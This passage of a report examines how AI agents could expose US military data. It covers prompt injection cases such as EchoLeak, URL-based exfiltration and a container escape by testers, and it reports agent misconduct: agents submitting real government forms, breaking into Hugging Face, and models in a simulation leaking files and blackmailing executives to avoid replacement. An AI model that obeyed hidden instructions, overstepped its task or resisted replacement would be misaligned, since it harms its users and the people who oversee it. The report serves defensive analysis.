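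OpenAI has not said publicly how much its staff can see. The need-to-know rule applies to them even though they have clearances. An engineer investigating why a model refused a request about a planned raid would need to see some of the request, but probably not the whole plan. The DoD could limit what engineers see by giving them test cases or redacted extracts instead of live conversations. But OpenAI cannot check how the military uses its model without learning something about that use.

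### Digital escorts

The best-documented case of a supplier's staff working close to military data involves ordinary cloud maintenance. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain DoD computer systems. The department's cloud rules bar foreign persons from its most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft, whose engineers work around the world, had got round this for nearly a decade by having US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", type in the engineers' commands.

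Suppose a DoD cloud service needed repair and an engineer in China took the job. An escort in the United States would join a video call and enter the engineer's commands into the government system. The engineer would decide what the system did without ever logging in.

The arrangement depended on the escort noticing a harmful command. Some escorts were former military personnel who had little programming experience and were paid barely more than the minimum wage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious, but he also said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. One serving escort told ProPublica that the escorts were trusting the engineers and could not really tell whether a command was harmful.

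Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts were specifically trained, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety. It said it had told the government about the escort arrangement. But John Sherman, the DoD's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known about it, and a spokesperson for DISA, which grants the department's provisional cloud authorisations, could find almost no one who had known. ProPublica did not find that any engineer had used the arrangement to attack or spy on the government.

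The affected data was at IL4 and IL5. GenAI.mil is also rated IL5, but that does not show that engineers in China worked on it. It opened five months later and began with a Google model. It was unclear whether other cloud companies used escorts. Google and Amazon declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond.

Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support DoD cloud services. In August 2025 Hegseth announced that the practice was over, and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate DoD investigation. Congress then used the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, to ban people in China and certain other hostile countries from accessing the department's cloud systems.

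The ban removes the most alarming version of the problem but does less about the weakness Erickson described. An escort who cannot understand a script is a poor check on an engineer, wherever that engineer is. A staff officer who approves an AI agent's commands without understanding them is a similarly poor check on the agent.

### A supplier that can change its model

A supplier could also cause harm without reading any messages, by changing how its model behaves. This is the security argument behind the DoD's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a label normally kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation followed a dispute in which the DoD wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack without human involvement.

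The argument has some force because nobody can read the billions of numbers that determine a language model's behaviour the way engineers can read ordinary software, line by line. A supplier could in principle train a model to refuse certain military tasks, or to do them badly, and tests might miss it. If an agent that summarises intelligence reports left out one kind of report, its users might not notice for months.

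In court filings, Anthropic denied that it could alter or switch off Claude once the model was running on the government's classified systems. If that is right, Anthropic could not use such changes to sabotage an operation in progress. The DoD would still depend on the company for the next version, as it would with any supplier. OpenAI may have more influence over its models during use, since its agreement lets it keep updating classifiers while the DoD uses them. The ability to change a model therefore cannot by itself explain why the DoD singled out Anthropic. The government could reply that a company that openly objects to some military uses has more reason to interfere. OpenAI, a competitor, told the government that Anthropic should not have the designation.

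Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 and called the DoD's actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2-1 for the DoD on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

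Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties argued in a supporting brief that the security rationale was a pretext, because the DoD had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

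## How can an agent expose the messages it reads?

An agent can expose a message even if its supplier is honest and its server has the right authorisation. It may send the text to an outside company, store it where other people can find it, or put it into a web search. It may answer the wrong person or show one user's messages to another. All of these can happen without an attacker, but an agent may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

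OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers, illustrates all of these. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), it became the sixth most popular project on GitHub, where programmers share code, within about five months of its first release. It is not a military system, and China has limited its use. But its developers publish its code and a frank account of its risks, so outsiders can examine it in ways they cannot with GenAI.mil.

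OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects to messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram. When a message arrives, the gateway sends it to a language model along with the chat history and stored notes, then works through tool calls much as the captain's agent did. The gateway typically runs with the same privileges as the person who installed it (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*), so it can open nearly any file its owner can.

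### An agent in the group chat

Suppose five officers plan the squadron's move in a Signal group, and one of them connects OpenClaw to his account to answer routine questions while he sleeps. According to OpenClaw's setup guide, *Signal*, the fastest way to connect it is to scan a QR code with the Signal app, which uses the same linked-devices feature that Russian hackers have abused. The agent then receives the group's messages without appearing in the list of members, so the other four officers may not know it is there.

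The guide recommends a separate phone number for the agent. Someone would then have to add that number to the group, where it would appear as a member under a name its owner chose. The colleagues could then notice it, but the agent would still receive everything they wrote from then on.

OpenClaw normally responds in a group only after the owner approves it, and the owner can also require members to address the agent by name. Even then, the gateway keeps recent messages that did not address the agent, up to 50 by default, and sends them to the model the next time someone addresses it. For example, if one officer posts the departure time at noon without addressing the agent, and a colleague asks the agent at one o'clock where to collect the fuel cards, the model also receives the departure time as background. The owner can shorten this buffer or turn it off.

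OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* describes the same 50-message buffer for WhatsApp and explains that the gateway transcribes voice notes from approved senders to check whether they mention the agent. If a note does not mention it, the transcript can still join the buffer, so spoken remarks may reach the model too.

Members of a private chat have always depended on each other's discretion, since any of them can take a screenshot. An agent increases the risk by copying messages automatically, including some that its owner has not read yet. If one officer in a group of five uses an agent, the other four officers' messages also go wherever that software sends them, however carefully those four protect their own phones.

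### Suppliers, stored copies and websites

Unless the officer runs the model on his own hardware, the gateway sends the group's messages to the company that hosts it. Matsuoka (2026) observes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that such a company can keep what users submit even if its model has no hidden flaw. If the messages include a Secret departure date, that information is already on a system not approved to hold it, even if the company's promises about storage and training are sincere.

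A model on the officer's own hardware avoids this route, and a model with no network connection cannot send anything out on its own. But models small enough to run on a single computer tend to be easy to manipulate. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns owners not to let small or old models read outside material if those models can also use tools. A unit that runs its own model to keep messages from a supplier could therefore make them easier for an attacker to steal.

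Copies of messages also build up on the owner's disk. OpenClaw's transcripts can include private messages, file contents and tool results, and any person or program with access to the files can read them, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. Signal's deletion timer removes only the app's own copies, so messages can remain in the transcript after they disappear from Signal. The developers advise owners to delete old transcripts they no longer need.

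OpenClaw automatically blanks out secrets in its logs and transcripts, and owners can add patterns to blank out, such as internal web addresses. This works best for things with a recognisable form, like passwords and access keys, and less well for details like a take-off time, which looks like any other time of day.

Stored text can also resurface in a different task. OpenClaw and similar agents keep long-term notes about their users, and the gateway adds any that seem relevant to each new request. If the agent notes on Monday that the squadron leaves on the ninth, it may include that date in a message to a caterer on Thursday without anyone having told it to share or withhold the date.

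An agent can also expose information from messages when it uses web tools. To check the weather at the squadron's destination on the day it arrives, the agent has to search for the place and date, which discloses both to the search site's operator. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure "benign oversharing" because it needs no attacker. The paper gives the example of an agent passing medical details that are appropriate in a health application to a restaurant-booking service, where they are not. A list of approved websites would not prevent this if the booking service were on it.

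Matsuoka also lists some less obvious ways for data to leak. A model can write a web address that contains private text, and requesting that address sends the text to whoever runs the site. Some programs load linked images or pages automatically, so the request may be sent without a click. Even looking up a website's numerical address can leak data contained in the site's name.

### Wrong recipients and other users

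OpenClaw's ordinary replies go back to the chat that prompted them. An agent with the messaging tool can also start messages in other conversations and apps by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. If the captain asks her agent to send Mike the arrival time, and she knows two people called Mike, the model has to choose one and could choose the wrong one. A person can make the same mistake, as the addition of Jeffrey Goldberg to the officials' Signal group showed, but a person has the name on the screen when pressing send. Owners can restrict the agent to the current conversation or app.

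An agent can also reveal too much in a reply to the right group. OpenClaw has optional settings that post the model's reasoning and tool results in the chat, which is useful for debugging. With these settings on, everyone in a group would see any file contents or web addresses the agent had just handled. The developers advise owners to keep them off in public rooms.

People who share an agent may see each other's material even when every message reaches the right recipient. In OpenClaw's default setup, private messages from different people enter the same main session. An agent that runs without a sandbox, which limits what software can reach, can also search every other session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* classes this as intended behaviour. The developers designed each gateway for one person or for a team whose members trust each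 other, and tell everyone else to run separate gateways.

That rule is reasonable for a family or a small company, but it fits badly with need to know, which also restricts people who trust each other. Two planners who have worked together for years may still have no right to read about each other's programmes. If they share one OpenClaw agent on its default settings, either could learn about the other's programmes by asking it.

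### A test of four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took the most popular agent of each of four types and tried 16 attacks on it, mostly with the recommended default settings. In some attacks, one of the agent's approved contacts made an improper request. Others used a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. This was realistic, since the security service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of such skills in February 2026.

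Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers reset before every attack. A monitor in the operating system recorded which files the agent changed and where it connected, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's account. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

| Agent | Design | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
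|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Wide range of features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside Nvidia's protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Similar assistant rebuilt for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small, simple program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Two attacks that required little skill succeeded against all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and the agent revealed it when a second user asked. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to an outsider on request. The four agents included IronClaw, whose makers put security first, and OpenClaw, whose developers could fairly say they never promised to keep one user's secrets from another.

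Sandboxes made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which does not use one by default, failed all five tests of access to protected files and settings. Nanobot passed all five with its sandbox switched on. Small mistakes let one of these attacks through on IronClaw and another on NemoClaw.

The choice of model mattered more than the researchers suggest. Their main test used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 succeeded. On IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from 7 to 6. Because of the cost, they did little to adapt the attacks to the stronger model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw still gave one user's secret to another, while on IronClaw the same model fetched the secret but returned a redacted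 version.

The test covered software from spring 2026. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have fixed some of them. OpenClaw still lists broad access to other users' sessions as its default.

### Why filters do not stop prompt injection

A modern processor can mark part of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so the captain's agent may treat a sentence in a supplier's email as an instruction. An attacker needs only her email address, not an account on her system or a malicious program.

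Restricting who may talk to the agent does not solve this, because the danger comes from what the agent reads. A trusted colleague can unknowingly forward a hostile document, and web pages and attachments can contain instructions just as emails can.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to label it as untrusted. It also removes character sequences that some models would mistake for the start of a new instruction from the user or the system. Both measures help, but the model may still follow an instruction inside the markers, because the label is only more text for it to interpret. The developers therefore assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model, and advise owners to set firm limits on its tools. They do not treat a successful prompt injection as a flaw in OpenClaw unless it also gets past one of those limits.

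Many systems check messages for suspicious text before the model reads them, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes. The filter also has to let through the many requests that are part of ordinary business. For example, the captain expects a supplier to ask when and where to deliver engine parts. An impostor can send the same question from a similar address, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two.

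Filters catch crude attempts and make an attacker work harder, but OpenClaw's developers cite published attack success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. Tran and colleagues argue more generally that any defence that relies on a language model's judgement is also unpredictable, so it cannot guarantee anything. They would put the decisive checks outside the agent, where its messages leave for the network.

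### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's work email and files. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

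An attacker only had to send the victim one email, and the victim did not have to click on anything in it. Copilot searches the user's mail and documents to answer questions, so it could retrieve the attacker's email while answering an unrelated question. The email's hidden instructions could then direct Copilot to anything else in its context.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, places EchoLeak in a family of attacks that researchers had already found in about a dozen products. In these attacks, hidden instructions make the assistant put private data into a web address that belongs to the attacker. When the address is requested, the attacker reads the data from the server's log.

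Microsoft had defences against both halves of the attack, but each had a gap. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. The attack also bypassed a safeguard that removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw still matters because Copilot was a finished product from a large company and already had filters in place. The repair closed this path, but Copilot and its competitors still read outside email alongside private files because that makes them useful.

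### Two commercial products under test

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research found similar weaknesses when they carried out authorised attacks on two commercial agent products, which they do not name.

One of the agents tested was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Anyone who could view a project could file a report, but the assistant started work only after the project's owner had tagged it. Its developers regarded the tag as consent to whatever the assistant then did. The testers hid instructions in formatting that appeared on the page as blank space, so the owner would see an ordinary bug report while the assistant processed the raw text, including the hidden instructions.

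The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, with the most dangerous options blocked. Some approved commands had little-known features that could start other commands, and the filter missed them. The testers used these features to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated space where the assistant ran, and opened a connection from it to an outside server. They could then reach stored copies of other projects that used the service. Existing monitoring did not flag this kind of malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal system.

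The other product was a platform on which customers could build their own agents. Its purpose resembled that of Google's Agent Designer on GenAI.mil, which the testers did not examine. When the testers asked for a program that would open a connection to the outside, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The platform did not restrict outgoing connections. Files from one session also remained in later ones, so one customer might have found another's files.

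Tests of two products in 2025 cannot show how common such faults are now. But the fault-report case exposes a weakness in human approval that better training would not fix, because the project owner could not see the instructions at all. Microsoft's digital escorts, by contrast, could see the commands they failed to understand.

### How often do attacks succeed?

The largest measurement comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with government institutes and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 participants on 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent message about a deadline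 as read and omit it from its summary.

About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. However, most scenarios did not count attacks that worked but left a visible trace, which a busy user might well miss.

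Later tests produced higher figures. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Newer models were not always safer. The later GPT-5.4 failed 12.6% of the time, less often than GPT-5 (26.3%) but more often than the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). An attacker who cannot steal a message may still be able to stop an agent from working properly. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a failure rate of 8.4%, but under attack its success rate on the user's real task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

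*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November study of attacks hidden in compliance documents, found an even wider spread between models. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 80% against three small open-weight models. For attempts to steal data, the rate was 2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% for the much older GPT-4o. These studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so the differences between their figures are weak evidence of whether the problem is growing. Developers evidently do not consider it solved. Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026. Reflection, one of the eight companies with a DoD agreement for classified networks, describes a new public contest in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with large prizes for attacks on working agent products.

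Even a low attack success rate matters when an agent reads mail all day. Suppose an agent receives 200 hostile messages over a year, and each has a 1% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. That chance falls below 5% only if fewer than about one in 3,900 hostile messages succeeds.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. For example, 200 copies of the same email from an attacker will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all of them work or none does, the chance of a leak stays at 1%, but a leak would mean 200 successes.

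Attackers who learn from their failures can raise the chance above 87%. If 150 messages each have a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then finds a wording that raises it to 10% for the remaining 50, the chance of at least one success is about 99.9%. Attackers can also borrow wordings that worked elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. An attack developed against one organisation's agent may therefore work against another's, which the 87% figure does not account for.

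### Five conditions for a leak

If no filter can bring the success rate to zero, an organisation has to make sure that a successful injection achieves little. Matsuoka sets out five conditions that must all hold before an agent can leak a secret to an attacker:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". The letters stand for access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, an open egress path (any route by which data can leave a system) and a receiver. The table applies these conditions to a hostile email that asks the captain's agent to put the squadron's destination into a web address.

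| Condition | In the captain's case | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a secret (S) | Her agent can open the delivery schedule | Have a separate agent, without access to the schedule, read outside mail |
| Trigger (T) | The agent reads the hostile email | Keep outside mail away from the agent |
| Authority to act (A) | The agent can open web pages | Take away its web tool |
| Open egress path (E) | The network lets the request out | Block every outside address that the task does not need |
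| Receiver (R) | The attacker reads the server's log | Have the server shut down |

Suppose the captain's unit blocks outside addresses and changes nothing else. The agent reads the email, follows the hidden instructions, finds the destination and composes the web address. When it tries to open the page, the network blocks the request, so nothing appears in the attacker's log. The same reasoning applies to each of the other rows. For example, an agent that cannot open the schedule cannot reveal it, even if it has been completely deceived.

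Every route the agent could use to send data out has to be closed. If the unit blocks websites but leaves email open, the agent can email the destination to the attacker. Microsoft tried to close the outbound route in Copilot by removing suspicious links from its answers, but the EchoLeak attack bypassed this defense.

Some conditions are also much easier to remove than others. The captain's unit rarely controls the attacker's server, cannot keep outside mail from an agent whose job is to answer suppliers, and cannot rely on filters to catch every hostile email. Limiting the agent's access, authority and egress is more promising, because separate software can enforce those limits whatever the model has read. OpenClaw's developers suggest one such arrangement, in which an agent without powerful tools reads untrusted material and passes a summary to the main agent. The summary can still carry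 a hostile instruction, so the main agent also needs limits.

The formula describes theft by an attacker, but military rules also cover disclosures with no attacker. If the captain's agent copies the Secret destination onto a server approved only for CUI, this is spillage, the appearance of sensitive information on a system not approved to hold it. It counts as spillage even if the server's owner never looks at the text and no web request is sent.

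## Which disclosures have been reported, and did they need an attacker?

The most serious public allegation about an AI agent and US military data does not depend on an attacker. On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a DoD system on NIPRNet. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, the agent worked there for two months and appears to have sent login credentials and a network map to an outside website. Accenture rejects the allegations, and the DoD declined to comment.

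### The Accenture allegations

Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*. It was the live production system, not a test copy.

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractor allegedly gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This reportedly gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls, which are meant to confirm that an authorised person is logging in.

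The agent also needed internet access for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, some passwords and the map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high-risk. A flaw in the site could let attackers plant instructions for a coding agent and use the agent to steal credentials.

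It is not certain whether an attacker was involved. The agent may have sent the material because the site was useful for its task, as when a programmer pastes an error message into an online tool without noticing that it contains a password. Or someone may have planted instructions on the site, which would make this a prompt injection. IBTimes UK reports no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case. Even if no attacker caused the disclosure, the site's operator, or anyone who later broke into the site, could have found working passwords for a DoD system.

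One of WIRED's sources feared that somebody could now log in without anyone knowing. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, said a network map could help an attacker pick out the important systems and see how they connect.

Former National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams worried more that the code could behave normally on NIPRNet, where the DoD often tests tools, and then do something malicious after being moved to a classified network. SIPRNet's isolation would not prevent this, because its software is brought in from outside. The attack would require someone to tamper with the code and reviewers to miss the change. WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

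Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not identify the investigators or say whether it denied that the contractor had connected the agent. A company could accept that an agent was connected and still deny that this broke any rule or exposed any data.

WIRED's sources also said that Accenture staff did not treat the discovery as urgent and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Contractors must report qualifying incidents within 72 hours. Triner said contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. Accenture's DoD contracts, worth nearly $605 million, would give it a reason not to report a breach, but they are not evidence that it withheld a report for that reason.

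Several points that would settle how serious the incident was are still open:

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| When did the agent run? | For about two months, earlier in 2026. The DoD excluded Claude from its supply chain in March, so the agent may have run before or after that. |
| Did it send the credentials and the map? | WIRED's sources say it "appears" to have done so. |
| Did anyone collect or use them? | There is no public evidence that anyone did. |
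| What does Accenture deny? | Wrongdoing. It has not said whether it also denies the connection and the transmission. |
| Did Accenture have to report it? | Nobody has publicly established whether the reporting clause applied. |

Some later accounts sound more certain than WIRED did. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of login credentials as "confirmed", and RBC-Ukraine's *Claude з правами адміна* states as fact that the agent sent out the passwords and a detailed map. Both rely on WIRED and cite no further evidence for these claims. Constantin, by contrast, notes that her publication had not verified the report. A reader who finds the story on five websites is therefore still relying on one investigation based on anonymous sources.

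Another incident involving Accenture is easy to confuse with this one. On 5 October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information about thousands of its employees. Reuters's sources said Accenture managed the platform, but the FBI did not name the company. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have exploited the flaw, so the FBI case probably had an attacker. IBTimes UK found no established link between the two contractors.

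### Restricted documents in public chatbots

A person can disclose sensitive information to an AI company without using an agent, by uploading it to a chatbot. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), not the DoD, but military staff handle similar documents.

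The files were unclassified but labelled "for official use only", which marks sensitive material that is not for public release. According to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, the uploads set off automated alerts designed to catch such disclosures. Senior DHS officials held an internal review in August 2025 to find out whether the uploads had done any harm, but its outcome was unknown when the story appeared.

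Most DHS employees could not use ChatGPT at the time. One unnamed official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get access and had then abused it. CISA replied that he had permission, that DHS controls were in place and that his use was "short-term and limited". It said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* also reports that CISA confirmed he used the chatbot for work.

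Both accounts could be accurate, because someone allowed to use a chatbot may still not be allowed to upload a particular document to it. CISA's published defence mainly concerns his access to the tool and does little to explain why he uploaded these documents.

The uploads put copies of the material on OpenAI's servers, but ChatGPT does not let one user open another's files. The Independent's suggestion that the uploads might have exposed the material to nearly a billion ChatGPT users therefore makes the danger sound more direct than it was. A model later trained on the text might repeat parts of it, but this is far from certain for a single document. The DHS controls may also have restricted such training, though CISA did not explain what those controls were.

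Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 to ask whether Politico's report was accurate (Grassley (2026)). He requested copies of the uploaded documents and the internal review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, since an alert cannot retrieve a file that has already left the agency.

The administration later moved Gottumukkala to a post at DHS headquarters, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a DHS official praised his work. He had faced other controversies by then, including a dispute over whether he had failed a polygraph test, so his transfer is weak evidence of how seriously DHS took the uploads.

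In a more traditional leak case, a federal grand jury in January 2026 charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor and Navy veteran, with five counts of unlawfully transmitting classified information and one of unlawfully retaining it. Over about two months, he allegedly used an encrypted messaging app to send information to a *Washington Post* reporter, including photographs of classified documents (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*).

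Prosecutors said he had acknowledged mishandling classified information, but he had not entered a plea when the grand jury brought these charges. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The indictment includes redacted images of the messages, which shows that investigators obtained them despite the encryption.

Perez-Lugones is accused of deliberately choosing a reporter as his recipient, and prosecutors say he told investigators that he was angry about recent government activity. His case involved no chatbot, and the alleged motive was different from that of an official who pastes a contract into ChatGPT. Such an official probably just wants help with the contract and may not think of OpenAI as a recipient.

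### Agents that exceeded their tasks

An agent can also send information to a place its user never chose. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that this happened to Anthropic during internal tests in 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not work, so the agent went to the real State Department website and used the form there.

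The tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic said its agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

The applications apparently did little harm, but the same behaviour could expose military information. Suppose the logistics captain asks her agent to practise filling in a customs declaration on a training website, using the real delivery details for the squadron's spare parts. The training site is down, so the agent finds the destination country's live customs site and submits the form there. This gives a foreign government the place and date of the delivery, even though nobody attacked the captain's system. The agent may then describe the task as complete.

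She could have told the agent to stop if the training site failed, but she would have needed to foresee the problem. A network rule that let the agent reach only the training site would have worked even if she hadn't foreseen it.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agent's abilities. Nobody had instructed it to attack anything, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had caused the breach. ISI's *Security Advisory* lists a news report that the agent used exposed credentials, which are login details that their owners have left where others can find them, at four services.

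This makes the Accenture allegations more worrying. If a DoD contractor's password did reach an insecure website, a hostile hacker could use it, but so could another company's AI agent that found it while trying to get around an unrelated obstacle.

Help Net Security also mentions agents that broke into Australian government computers without instructions to attack. A Nextgov/FCW headline displayed with *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. The Census Bureau and the commission both publish large amounts of data, so the agents may not have obtained anything restricted. The attempt on the education site is harder to explain as ordinary browsing.

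It is hard to say whether these incidents had an attacker. Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems, just as if a criminal had broken in. But no person had decided to break in, so a defence that depends on identifying hostile people would not have helped.

The US Army's cyber command is seeking a tool that could act this independently. The tool, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, would enter an enemy network, find targets, copy itself to other devices and then erase itself. The project's published description requires it to "operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists. Experts warned that such agents might pass through civilian networks on the way to a target. If an agent built to report back as little as possible entered the wrong network, its operators would have little evidence of it.

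### Would an agent leak files on purpose?

In the visa and Hugging Face incidents, the agents seem to have been pursuing the tasks their developers gave them. *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether a model would knowingly betray the organisation it worked for.

The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model could read internal email, including confidential material, and send messages without approval. The researchers gave it a harmless business goal, then revealed either that the company's plans conflicted with that goal or that the company was going to replace the model. In the leaking scenario, the model could also pass confidential information to an outsider who either shared its goal or promised to keep it running on other servers.

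All 16 models leaked information at least some of the time. An explicit instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced the leaking but did not stop it. In a similar companion scenario, the models could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.

Those rates are not estimates of how often agents leak in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals or avoid replacement. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have recognised the situation as artificial. In a variant of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail much more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

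The experiment is also dated because its models are several generations old. The more recent GPT-5.5 gave one OpenClaw user's secret to another user in the test by Pirch and colleagues, but that failure does not require a conflict between the model's goals and its owner's. It is probably the more pressing risk for a military office that shares an agent.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table gives the cause that best explains each case. It includes the Signal chat and EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, for comparison.

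| Main cause | Case | Did it need an attacker? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error | Strike plans sent to a Signal group that included a journalist | No | Established by the DoD's inspector general |
| User error | CISA director's ChatGPT uploads | No | Unnamed officials described the files; CISA confirmed that he used ChatGPT |
| Excess permission | Personal coding agent on NIPRNet | Apparently not | Unnamed sources; Accenture rejects the allegations |
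| Hostile input | EchoLeak | Yes | Researchers demonstrated it; Microsoft knew of no real theft |
| Agent's own choice | Visa applications | No | Anthropic and the State Department have both described it |
| Agent's own choice | Hugging Face breach | No person directed the attack | OpenAI acknowledged its model's role |
| Agent's own choice | Leaks in the 2025 experiment | No, but an outsider had to be willing to receive the files | Simulation only |

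The Perez-Lugones case does not fit any of these causes, because prosecutors allege that a person leaked the information deliberately.

Several cases have more than one cause. If the Accenture allegations are true, the contractor wrongly connected the agent, the credentials gave it far more access than it needed, and the agent sent those credentials to an unsuitable website. Excess permission is the most useful label because narrower access would have limited the damage from the other two failures. An agent that could edit one program but had no passwords or network map could not have sent out either.

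Agents may get broader permissions as they take on more work. TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic, in filings for its stock market listing, describes future "virtual collaborators" with access rights granted by the organisations that use them. An organisation that gives such an agent an employee's full access would repeat the contractor's alleged mistake, even if it approved the software first.

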